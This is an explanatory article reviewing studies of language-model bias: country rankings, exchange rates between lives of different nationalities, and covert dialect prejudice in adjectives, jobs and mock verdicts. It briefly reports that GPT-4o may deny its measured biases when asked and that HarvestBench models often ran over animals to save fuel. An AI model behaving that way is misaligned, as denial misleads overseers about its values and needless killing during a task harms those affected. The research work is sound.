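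Kerche and colleagues have not yet compared their rankings with official figures, so nobody knows how many of the 311 are accurate. "More LGBTQ+ friendly" can be checked against laws and opinion surveys, and "Happier" against polls that ask people how happy they are. The model's happiness ranking of US states, however, seems to follow income and life expectancy rather than people's answers to such polls.

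ChatGPT's ranking of places by whose people are "smarter" seems to reflect reputation more than test scores, which would at least be evidence about schools. India is in the top group, while Botswana, which has a higher adult literacy rate, is in the middle at best. The fame of Indian engineers probably explains India's position better than its schools do. News coverage may also have influenced the British list of racist places. Burnley and Bradford, two of the three "most racist" places, both had race riots in 2001, but a riot a generation ago is weak evidence about the people who live there now.

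Language models estimate people's attitudes unreliably, even where surveys have measured them. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two open models with the European Social Survey on 42 questions in 30 countries. The models reproduced the differences between countries moderately well on some questions and poorly on others. Depending on the answer format, a model could rank countries in the right order or in reverse. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries gave better estimates of a country's level than the models did.

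### How firm are the preferences?

When Kerche and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer 97% of the time. That sounds like a firm opinion, but it owes a lot to a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The researchers set it to 0.1, and lowering the temperature exaggerates any preference:

odds at the new setting = original odds^(1 ÷ temperature)

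A model can pick the same country almost every time at a low temperature even if its preference is mild. If it picks Germany over another country 60% of the time at the standard temperature of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and the model picks Germany 98% of the time.

The preferences were not transitive either. A model could choose A over B and B over C, then fail to choose A over C. Kerche and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it happened often enough that they asked about every pair instead of inferring some of the results. It also means that the model isn't reading its answers from a single stored list. The researchers built the ranking by adding up wins, so a country can rank above another that beats it head to head. Patterns that cover most of a continent are much more reliable than a country's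 exact rank, which deserves little trust.

GPT-4o-mini may also differ from the larger GPT-4o more than the audit suggests. Their choices differed by only about 3%, but that comparison used a single question, about LGBTQ+ friendliness. Laws and surveys partly answer that question, and both models could have learned from them, so the models might agree less on a question about vibes.

OpenAI objected to the method when journalists asked about it. In Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026), a company spokesperson said that forced choices and older models reflect neither typical use nor current behaviour. Eastern Eye, citing The Telegraph, reported that OpenAI also said the latest ChatGPT has extra safeguards. The audit did bypass the ordinary chat product by sending questions through OpenAI's service for programmers. But the quoted replies include no test results for a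 newer model, and nobody seems to have run the full audit on one.

### Newer models and other tasks

In a smaller retest, reported in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models from other companies to compare 15 countries. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen 3 model and two Llama models. Four questions were matters of taste: vibes, beautiful people, cool people and interesting culture. The other two were about democracy and life expectancy, for which there are published figures.

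The researchers varied the task. A model might have to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or might get the question with no task. It could write out some reasoning before choosing. The researchers ran each question 20 times in both orders for every task, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model.

On matters of taste, Claude, Mistral and Qwen favoured the Global South (mostly poorer countries, here including Brazil, India and Kenya). These models come from the United States, France and China respectively, so the developer's country doesn't explain the direction of the preference. Kerche and colleagues found the opposite preference in GPT-4o-mini. The gap between North and South changed from task to task by only 0.4 places on average for the two factual questions, compared with 1.9 places for matters of taste.

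All five models shifted towards richer countries when they had no writing task and towards poorer ones when they wrote a video script. Kerche and colleagues used a question with no writing task, which tends to make the preference for northern countries look larger. In the larger Llama model, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%.

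The retest is too narrow to overturn the original audit. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini, and they left out the trait "smarter", which gave the starkest result. They also left out the poorest countries, such as Chad, and included only Kenya and Nigeria from Africa. Costa Rica had already ranked first for vibes in the original audit, so a southern preference on that question is not entirely new. A favourable average can also hide a country that does badly. In Mistral's answers to the bare question, France and the United States won every consistent choice against Saudi Arabia across all six traits combined.

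Both studies used only English. *Location Not Found* (2026) used several languages and let 32 models answer freely, which avoids two of the objections to the audit, but it measured a different bias, which is how often a model gives an answer that fits the United States. American answers made up 50% of the models' output but only 26% of the answers in the test data. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. A model can default to American answers without rating Americans above other people, so this study is no substitute for repeating the rankings in Arabic or Hindi. In the earlier test, where models judged sentences about countries, switching to Russian or Chinese did not remove the pattern, which suggests that changing the language would not remove it from the rankings either.

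### Can anyone correct it?

Kerche and colleagues call the bias "an intrinsic feature of generative AI" that more data and better fairness measures will not fix. They argue that centuries of publishing in a few rich countries shaped the written record, and that a model trained on that record has the same gaps. They still recommend that companies report their sources and refusal rates by region and pay communities to digitise local archives, and that regulators require independent audits. They think these steps would reduce harm and make the bias easier to see, but would not end it.

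They have good reason to say that no collection of text is neutral, and Crawford and Paglen argued much the same about ImageNet's photographs. But a particular ranking may still be correctable. Manvi and colleagues found a sixfold difference in bias scores between models released at about the same time, and three of the five models in the later retest leaned the other way on matters of taste. The order also reverses when models trade lives of one nationality against another, as they then value people in poorer countries more highly. If the written record alone determined the direction of the bias, models trained on much of the same web should not differ this much.

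A model with a reversed preference still favours some places over others, however. For a question like "Which country has more beautiful people?", Manvi and colleagues would accept the same rating for everyone, a random answer or a refusal. Companies can train models to refuse. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 prompts that described two regions as equivalent and asked for a choice. GPT-3.5 named a region in 95 cases and Llama 3 in 78. The paper's scale records whether a model chooses, and GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5. Models with low scores more often responded that they lacked the information to choose, so a low score does not show which region a model would favour if it had to answer. GPT-4 Turbo's hidden ratings give reason to expect that some preference remains.

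A model can refuse a question that nobody needs answered, but refusing is less useful to an employer or university that has asked it to select people. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) tested six models on choices in education, work and social life between candidates who differed only in the region they came from. Region alone could change which candidate a model picked. In a separate test of stereotypes, the same models distinguished between regions more on ability and ambition than on how people treat others. An employer can remove the region from an application, but the applicant's writing style may still reveal it.

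## How models trade lives of one nationality against another

ChatGPT's rankings of places favour rich countries, but chatbots favoured people in poorer countries over Americans and Europeans when *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whose lives they would rather save. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, led the study. The study's best-known finding is that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

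The study's broader purpose was to find out whether a language model has values or only a collection of unrelated opinions. The researchers checked whether a single number for each outcome, called its utility, could predict which of two outcomes a model would pick. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, including a free kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted 92% of the choices they had held back for checking, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) reported a similar result with ethical scenarios, in which at least one model from each major provider chose almost as if it followed a stable utility function.

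### From choices to an exchange rate

In the nationality experiment, researchers give the model two options, each stating a number of people and their country. They introduce the options as observations about the state of the world, and the model must reply with only "A" or "B". They repeat each pair, usually ten times in each order, and count the answers.

They then look for utilities that reproduce those counts. Because models don't always give the same answer, the method assigns each option a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a fixed value:

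probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μX − μY) ÷ √(σX² + σY²))

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ² measures how much its utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

Next, the researchers fit a curve to the average utilities for each country:

U = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, b is the utility of saving one person, and a measures how strongly utility depends on N. Because utility depends on the logarithm of N, going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The researchers leave out curves that fit poorly.

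The exchange rate comes from the point at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. If a is the same for both countries, the calculation is:

a × ln(N₁) + b₁ = a × ln(N₂) + b₂

N₂ ÷ N₁ = e^((b₁ − b₂) ÷ a)

With a = 1, a gap of 0.7 between the two values of b gives a rate of 2, so saving two people from the second country counts as much as saving one from the first. A gap of 3, about four times as large, gives a rate of 20, which is ten times as large.

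The rate also depends on a. In an invented example, the square root in the first formula equals 1, and the gap between Nigeria and the United States is 0.6. The model would then choose one Nigerian over one American 73% of the time, which is a fairly mild preference. If a is 0.2, the rate is still 20, because 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. If a is 1, a rate of 20 requires a gap of 3, and the model would choose the Nigerian 99.9% of the time. The same rate can therefore come from a strong preference for one nationality, or from a weaker one in a model whose choices depend little on how many people it saves.

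### The published rates

GPT-4o valued Nigerians most, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and finally Americans. The pseudonymous researcher Arctotherium (2025) reads the chart as showing that the model valued Nigerians about 20 times as much as Americans. In a similar chart for religion, the model valued one atheist's life about the same as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues call such biases morally concerning and say GPT-4o may deny them when asked directly.

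The conference version of the paper doesn't print the wording of the options about lives, so it is hard to tell which question produced these figures. Arctotherium attributes the figure of 20 to a measure called "deaths", and the paper's lead author has said that the options specified people "who would otherwise die". But the team's released code includes a notebook that loads a measure called "terminal_illness" and draws a chart identical to the published one. In that measure, an option describes a number of people saved from terminal illness, and the phrase "who would otherwise die" belongs to a separate measure. The notebook is the best evidence of the three, so the published rates probably come from the "terminal_illness" measure.

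### The rerun on newer models

In October 2025, Arctotherium ran the code on newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The headline results concern race, sex and immigration status, so they mostly extend the original finding to other groups rather than replicate it for nationality. Most of the models valued white people and men less than others. With the terminal illness wording, Sonnet 4.5 valued white people one-eighth as much as black people and one-eighteenth as much as South Asians. GPT-5 valued white people one-twentieth as much as the other racial groups, which it valued almost equally.

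The comparison between immigrants and native-born Americans comes closest to comparing nationalities, and its direction differed between models. GPT-5 valued most kinds of immigrant two to three times as much as native-born Americans. DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans 6.5 times as much as immigrants in general and 4.3 times as much as skilled immigrants.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in this test, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans. It ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms describe the same people. A preference about whom to save should not depend on what those people are called. The model was probably responding in part to how friendly or hostile each phrase sounds, and its answers could still be consistent enough to fit a utility curve.

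Grok 4 Fast was the only model that came close to treating people equally by race and sex. Arctotherium believes xAI, Grok's developer, did this deliberately, but that is an inference from the results. All these models are more than a year old.

### Spelling out who dies

In the original question, each option describes who is saved but not what happens to everyone else. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a choice as a trade, in which saving one group means losing the other. A critic suspected that the models were instead comparing two pieces of news and picking the more welcome one. To test this, the critic reran the GPT-4o experiment with the released code, then repeated it with the fate of both groups included in every option. For example, one reworded option might be that 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims survive and 600 Christians die.

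| Results for GPT-4o | Wording | Americans per Japanese | Americans per Nigerian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | Probably "saved from terminal illness" | about 10 | about 20 |
| Critic's rerun | "Saved from terminal illness" | 6.2 | about 12 |
| Critic's rerun | One group survives, the other dies | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Rewording the question to state its intended meaning cut the exchange rate between Nigerian and American lives from about 12 to 2. With a = 1, this means the gap between the curves fell from 2.5 to 0.7. The order of the three countries stayed the same. The number of Christian lives that GPT-4o would trade for one atheist's life also fell, from 5.9 to 1.4.

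The critic also found an answer from the smaller GPT-4o-mini that is hard to explain as a trade. Given a choice between saving one Muslim from a terminal illness and receiving $30, the model had a 68% probability of taking the money. Its stated reason was that the money would bring it "a tangible benefit", and it did not mention that the person would die as a result. When the options stated that the person would die, it chose to save them more than 99.9% of the time. The lead author could not reproduce the first answer and noted that sums of money were near the bottom of the fitted rankings anyway. The critic accepted the point about the rankings but found that the model's probabilities for the same question changed from one run to the next.

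If the options are read as news reports, a preference for the Nigerian option doesn't have to mean that Nigerian lives count for more. The critic gave the example of malaria, which is common in Nigeria. A report that a Nigerian has survived it is simply good news, while a report that an American has survived it also suggests that there may be an outbreak in the United States. The lead author replied that the actual question carries no such hint, because it is about terminal illness, which people get everywhere. That is a reasonable answer to the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why the rewording shrank the rates so much. The author also replied that stating both outcomes describes a different situation, so the utilities need not match. If so, the original figures don't describe the situation most readers of "ten Americans for one Japanese" will have imagined.

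The conference version of the paper adds several tests of wording. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions among software engineering tasks. They also replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with the originals. However, none of the changes specified what happens to the people the model doesn't choose. Exchange rates can also change a lot despite a high correlation, which mostly shows that the options keep their relative positions. The critic's three countries, for example, kept their order even though the rate between the first and the last fell by five-sixths.

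### A neutral option and time to reason

The question also doesn't allow the answer many people would give, that the lives are worth the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether survey results about a model's cultural values reflect the model or the survey's design. They showed that adding a neutral option to a rating scale can greatly change the results. They also looked at the exchange rates and found that GPT-4o treated the nationalities as equal when it could give a neutral answer.

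Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method already allows for indifference. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to choose option A whichever order the options appear in, and averaging the two orders turns that into a 50–50 split. For example, it always chose A when the options were $3,000 and a car. With $10,000 instead, it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging also made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

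This defence is fairly strong, because a model with no leaning between nationalities would have produced rates close to 1 even under a forced choice, and GPT-4o did not. When a neutral option lets GPT-4o call the lives equal, the leaning has little effect on its answer, but that doesn't prove the forced choice created the leaning. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of people's morality and intelligence differed in the underlying probabilities but hardly at all in the visible scores.

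Reasoning seems to weaken the preference as well. The lead author told critics that the rates moved much closer to 1 when a model could reason before answering, and compared answers given without reasoning to snap judgments and those given with it to considered ones. The team planned to add these results to the paper, but the conference version doesn't include them, so it is unclear how close to 1 the rates came. The claim is plausible, since Qwen's preference for China in invented disputes also shrank when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning.

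How reassuring this is depends on how the model is used. Today's assistants usually reason before they answer a hard question, so a person who asks one about a matter of life and death would probably get the considered answer. But a program that sorts thousands of aid requests might ask a model for a single-letter answer each time, to save money or because the decision is urgent, and it would then be sorting them by the model's snap judgments.

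### How much of the preference is real

GPT-4o favored some nationalities over others when pressed to choose, but the method accounts for most of the reported size of that preference. Its direction is more reliable, since the model favored Nigerians over Japanese people and Japanese people over Americans in both the original study and the critic's rerun, under both wordings. The size depended on the wording, on whether a neutral answer was available and on whether the model could reason first. Rates such as 10 or 20 therefore don't measure how GPT-4o values lives in general. Even the remaining rate of 2 is uncertain evidence of bias, because the critic doubted that the experiment was precise enough for an unbiased model to produce exactly equal rates.

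The cause is also uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models get larger, their utilities become more alike, even across companies, and suspect overlapping training text is the reason. But they tested finished assistants without comparing them with their base models, so the leaning could equally have come from post-training. Companies train assistants not to demean disadvantaged groups, and a model could overgeneralise this into favouring them.

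Writing about charity is another possible source. Much of it argues that a donation saves more lives in a poor country than in a rich one. That argument is about cost, so it doesn't apply to the experiment, which fixed the number of lives. But a model could have learned simply that saving Nigerians is especially good. This would also help explain why the same kind of model can rank poor countries low for intelligence but high for the value of saving their people's lives. Text that presents a country mainly as a place in need of help supports both rankings.

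### From answers to decisions

Another critic listed three ways a reader might interpret "ten Americans for one Japanese". GPT-4o might recommend military plans that sacrifice almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person. It might count one Japanese life as equal to ten American lives when comparing charities. Or, if it ran a company, it might accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees as among Japanese employees. Researchers could test each interpretation by changing the nationalities in a simulation, but the experiment included no such test.

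Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that utilities predict more than a model's choice between two lettered options. They asked models open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that two ways of asking about a preference often agree, although the question was hypothetical and concerned paintings rather than lives. The lead author argues that stated preferences matter even without harmful acts, since most people would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country. But unlike someone who volunteers such an opinion, GPT-4o expressed a preference only because the researchers required one.

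The closest evidence on how nationality affects models' behaviour comes from *PowerBench*, where models also leaned against Americans who stood to lose power, but only slightly. Helping someone outmanoeuvre a rival is very different from deciding who lives, so the effect could still be larger in a hospital or a war. But the result suggests that models can show a dramatic exchange rate between lives and still treat nationalities almost equally in ordinary requests.

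A recent experiment involving animals shows how researchers could measure the trade-off through models' actions. In HarvestBench (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models each direct two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or swerve and use extra fuel. The instructions set a harvest goal that does not include the animals. The share of animals killed ranged from 0.4% to 98.8% across the models, and more capable models did not consistently kill fewer. All nine competently avoided rocks that cause damage, so the deaths resulted from the models' choices rather than driving errors.

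Because swerving uses fuel, researchers can work out an exchange rate from the test without asking the model what it values. A version in which a model sends ambulances or food to people of different nationalities would be much better evidence than a questionnaire. Researchers could then give the same models the original forced choices and check whether the results agree. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses this kind of design for general values, correlating models' answers to a questionnaire with their choices in thousands of scenarios.

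### Whose valuation would replace it?

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They used a larger model to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent the public, and gave its members profiles from US census data. Six simulated citizens voted on each question, and the researchers trained a small Llama model to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased. They don't report new exchange rates between nationalities.

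An illustration in the paper shows the hoped-for result as one American life for one Norwegian life, but a simulated assembly would not necessarily produce that. The simulated citizens were all American, and real people often care more about their compatriots than about strangers abroad, so a faithful simulation might reverse the bias. The larger model that played the citizens may also have favored some nationalities over others. A developer who wants a model to value lives equally would do better to decide on that openly and train for it directly.

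## How models judge people by their dialect

The questions about whose life to save named each person's nationality, but a person's writing can also hint at their nationality or race. A bias is overt if it appears when someone names a group, and covert if it appears when only a clue, such as a dialect, points to the group. Developers who test a model only with named groups can remove its overt bias and never notice its covert bias.

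### From recordings to tweets

Linguists were measuring covert bias in people long before language models existed. In the matched guise technique, which the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960, one person records the same message in two languages or dialects. Listeners, who believe they are hearing different speakers, rate each one for traits such as intelligence or friendliness. Because the voice and the message stay the same, a difference in the ratings must come from what listeners think of people who speak each language or dialect. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) explain in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* that researchers traditionally hide the purpose of the test, because listeners who knew it might give the answers they thought respectable.

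Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). They studied African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. The dialect has its own grammatical rules. For example, "she be drinking" means that she usually drinks, not that she is drinking now. Many Americans look down on the dialect. In one experiment the researchers cite, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy in this dialect than in standard American English.

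Their version, matched guise probing, replaces the recordings with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. Where one tweet has "they be feelin too real", for example, its partner has "they feel too real". The researchers put each tweet into an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. They never mentioned race. They then scored each adjective:

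association = average over all pairs of ln(probability after the African American English tweet ÷ probability after the standard one)

The table works through the word "lazy" with three pairs and invented probabilities.

| Pair | After African American English | After standard American English | Ratio | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.40% | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.25% | 1.2 | +0.18 |
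| 3 | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The average score is +0.12, so "lazy" is about 13% more likely after tweets in the dialect than after tweets in standard English. A score of 0 would mean that the dialect makes no difference, and a negative score would mean that the word is more likely after standard English. Dividing the two probabilities cancels out how common a word is, so "loud" could be ten times as likely as "lazy" after every tweet and still score 0.

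### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 date from 2019, and the newest model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results describe models that few people still use.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and among the five that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English. The other two were "musical" and "religious" in the 1933 study, and "dirty" and "rude" in the models.

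On this basis, Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is loose, and Nguyen and Rosseel object that the people and the models received different material. The people described a race that the researchers had named, while the models described the unnamed writers of tweets. The conclusion also concerns which words ranked highest, not how strongly the models preferred them. A longer preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), measures that strength by taking the average association of the 1933 adjectives and subtracting the average for all the others. GPT-3.5 had the highest figure, 0.187, which means that the dialect made the 1933 words about 21% more likely relative to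 the rest.

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models tied the dialect most closely to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least closely to psychologist, professor and economist. For each 0.1 increase in a job's association with the dialect, its prestige rating in an American survey was about 0.8 points lower on a nine-point scale. The association explained 19% of the variation in prestige. This result rests mainly on the older models. In GPT-3.5 the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, partly because that model linked the dialect so strongly to music and entertainment. The researchers could not run the same calculation for GPT-4 because OpenAI restricted access to its probabilities.

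In the hypothetical trials, a prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's words, and ended with "He should be". The model could continue with "acquitted" or "convicted". In a second version, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| | Convicted, African American English | Convicted, standard English | Death sentence, African American English | Death sentence, standard English |
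| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Only T5 showed no difference in death sentences. The researchers measured how likely each verdict was without any tweet, then counted whichever verdict the tweet made relatively more likely. The gap between the dialects is therefore meaningful, but the percentages don't show how many defendants a model would condemn if asked directly. In a similar test of intelligence, GPT-4 assigned a low IQ to 94.5% of the writers in African American English and 83.0% of those in standard English.

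### Kind words for a named group

The results were very different when the researchers replaced the tweets with the statement that a person "is black". The table lists the five adjectives each model linked most closely to the group.

| Model | Race named | Dialect only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
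| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

OpenAI post-trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not GPT-3, on people's ratings of the models' answers. On a scale from −2 to +2, the favourability of the words for the named group rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to +1.05 in GPT-3.5. (The journal version prints the first figure without its minus sign, probably by mistake.) The words for the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. The gap therefore grew from 0.9 points to 2.1, almost entirely because the overt stereotypes became more favourable.

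Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to what developers and raters notice. The web contains both open racism and parodies of the dialect, and a base model learns from both. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of the training text, and raters mark it down. Few of them think about dialect, and the common sets of feedback examples include none that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding such examples. GPT-3.5 was also trained on newer text than GPT-3, so feedback may not account for the whole change.

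Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. Each was given the same problems and correct answers, with the problems worded in different dialects. Most preferred one dialect, but the preference was small and varied by subject. On average they favoured standard English for algorithms and African American English for planning. Scores like these would not correct a prejudice that a model had already learned. Filtering the training text may make the prejudice worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which filters for quality and abuse removed a disproportionate amount of African American writing.

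Hofmann and colleagues say that feedback training hides a racism that remains underneath. Their figures show only that training changed the words models produce after "black" but not those they produce after text in the dialect. Under either description, the practical result is the same for a user who writes in the dialect and never mentions race.

### Two tweets side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed the models one tweet at a time, but an employer with a shortlist compares candidates with each other. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test whether comparison matters. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, first alone and then next to the other tweet in its pair. These models date from 2024,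 so they are newer than GPT-4 but no longer current.

The study reports effect sizes:

effect size = average difference between the two tweets' scores ÷ standard deviation of that difference

Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets alone, they favored standard English on almost every trait, with effects of about 0.6 to 0.7 for how articulate the tweet was and less than 0.2 for determination. When the models rated tweets side by side, DeepSeek's effects grew by 52% on average and exceeded 0.5 on every trait except determination. The gaps also widened for most traits in the other two models. The result may not hold for every model, since other versions of Llama showed weaker effects in this test than Llama 3.1 8B did.

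The paired test probably exaggerates how much dialect would affect a real shortlist. Both tweets carry the same message, so only their wording can lead a model to score them differently, while real candidates also differ in experience and in what they say. But the models could have given both tweets the same score.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They trained Llama to give each tweet in African American English the same score it had given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to rate fairly sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

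### Naming a German dialect

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and people often think of dialect speakers as rural and less educated. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven varieties, among them Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They paired each of 350 texts from the dialect editions of Wikipedia with a standard German translation that a native speaker had corrected.

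Each prompt described two writers, either by quoting the paired texts or by stating only that one writes in standard German and the other in a dialect such as Bavarian. In the first task, the model assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to one writer or the other. In the second, it wrote short profiles of both and then recommended, for example, which one should talk to an employer hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers. Scores run from −1 to +1, where +1 means every answer fits the stereotype.

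Given the texts, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education decisions, meaning that about 95% of its recommendations followed the stereotype. The forced choice may make a mild leaning look much stronger, as in ChatGPT's rankings of countries. Some of the traits are also less damning than others. Assuming that a Bavarian writer would like a house near open fields is partly a guess about where dialect speakers live, but sending the same person to the farmworkers' stall treats dialect as a sign of little education.

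Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. Among statistically significant differences, naming had the stronger effect in 70% of cases with adjectives and 88% with decisions. Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse, which differences in study design may explain.

| Study | What the prompt named | How the models judged | Effect of naming, compared with showing the dialect |
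| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race | One at a time | Much more favourable words |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect | One at a time | Less bias in two of three models |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect | Side by side | More bias in two of three models |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect | Side by side | More bias in most cases |

The prompts in the American study named a race, while those in the German study named a dialect. Companies work hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, but Bui and colleagues point out that safety work largely overlooks dialect, so the words "Bavarian dialect" probably trigger few safeguards. Results from Kondapally and colleagues support this reading, because their models showed more bias against African American English when the prompt named it, at least when tweets were shown in pairs. Their results for single tweets suggest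 that the side-by-side format also contributes. The German texts may matter too, because an encyclopedia article in Low German shows that its writer is literate, and a label alone gives the model no such evidence against the stereotype. No single experiment has varied all of these conditions, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

### Dialect, spelling or informality

A model might mark down "they be feelin too real" because the text looks careless, whoever wrote it. To measure how a single spelling affects readers' impressions of a tweet and its writer, Nguyen and Rosseel had 217 people born in Britain rate pairs of tweets that differed in one word, such as "working" and "workin" or "certainly" and "certianly". The unconventional spellings lowered the average rating for formality from 66 to 22 out of 100 and for the writer's carefulness from 75 to 33. They also made the writer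 seem 11 years younger.

Models reacted to the spellings similarly to people, mainly when they saw both versions together. GPT-5's reactions correlated with people's at 0.52 when the tweets were shown in pairs and 0.17 when they were rated alone. Some of the extra bias in the side-by-side study could therefore be a reaction to spelling. The study's largest effects were for traits like "articulate" and "unsophisticated", which describe the writing as much as the writer.

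Hofmann and colleagues ran several tests of this on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The table shows how strongly each kind of text evoked the 1933 stereotypes. The figures can be compared only within each test.

| Test | Text | Strength of stereotypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets | African American English | 0.097 |
| Tweets | Standard English with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories | African American English | 0.029 |
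| Stories | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories | Indian English | 0.006 |
| Single features | "she be drinking" | 0.111 |
| Single features | "she finna help" (she's about to help) | 0.070 |
| Single features | "fixin to", a Southern equivalent of "finna" | 0.033 |
| Single features | "he am going", an invented error | −0.005 |

A general bias against errors or unfamiliar text can't explain how the models responded to the dialect. Tweets with random errors had half the effect of tweets in the dialect, although they were much harder for the models to predict. "He am going" breaks the rules of standard English as plainly as "she be drinking" does, but it evoked no stereotype.

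Random errors are a poor imitation of informal writing, however, and the translators did more than change the dialect. They made the texts tidier by adding full stops, replacing "trippin" with "overreacting" and changing a racial slur, which the writer had used casually, to "guy". One of them also seems to have misread "finna" as "finally".

The researchers' second set of tweets, which were unpaired and written by different people, partly controls for tidiness. The ones in standard English are just as casual, with swearing and "lol". The gap in conviction rates fell from 8.5 percentage points to 2.7, as one would expect if tidiness had been part of the cause, but the gap in death sentences rose from 3.0 points to 8.5. The topics also differed in this set, so neither change has a single clear explanation.

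The German study is stronger on this point because it uses encyclopedia articles, which are unlikely to contain much slang. Bui and colleagues also scrambled the standard versions by altering about half the words. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the scrambled text, though not every difference was statistically significant.

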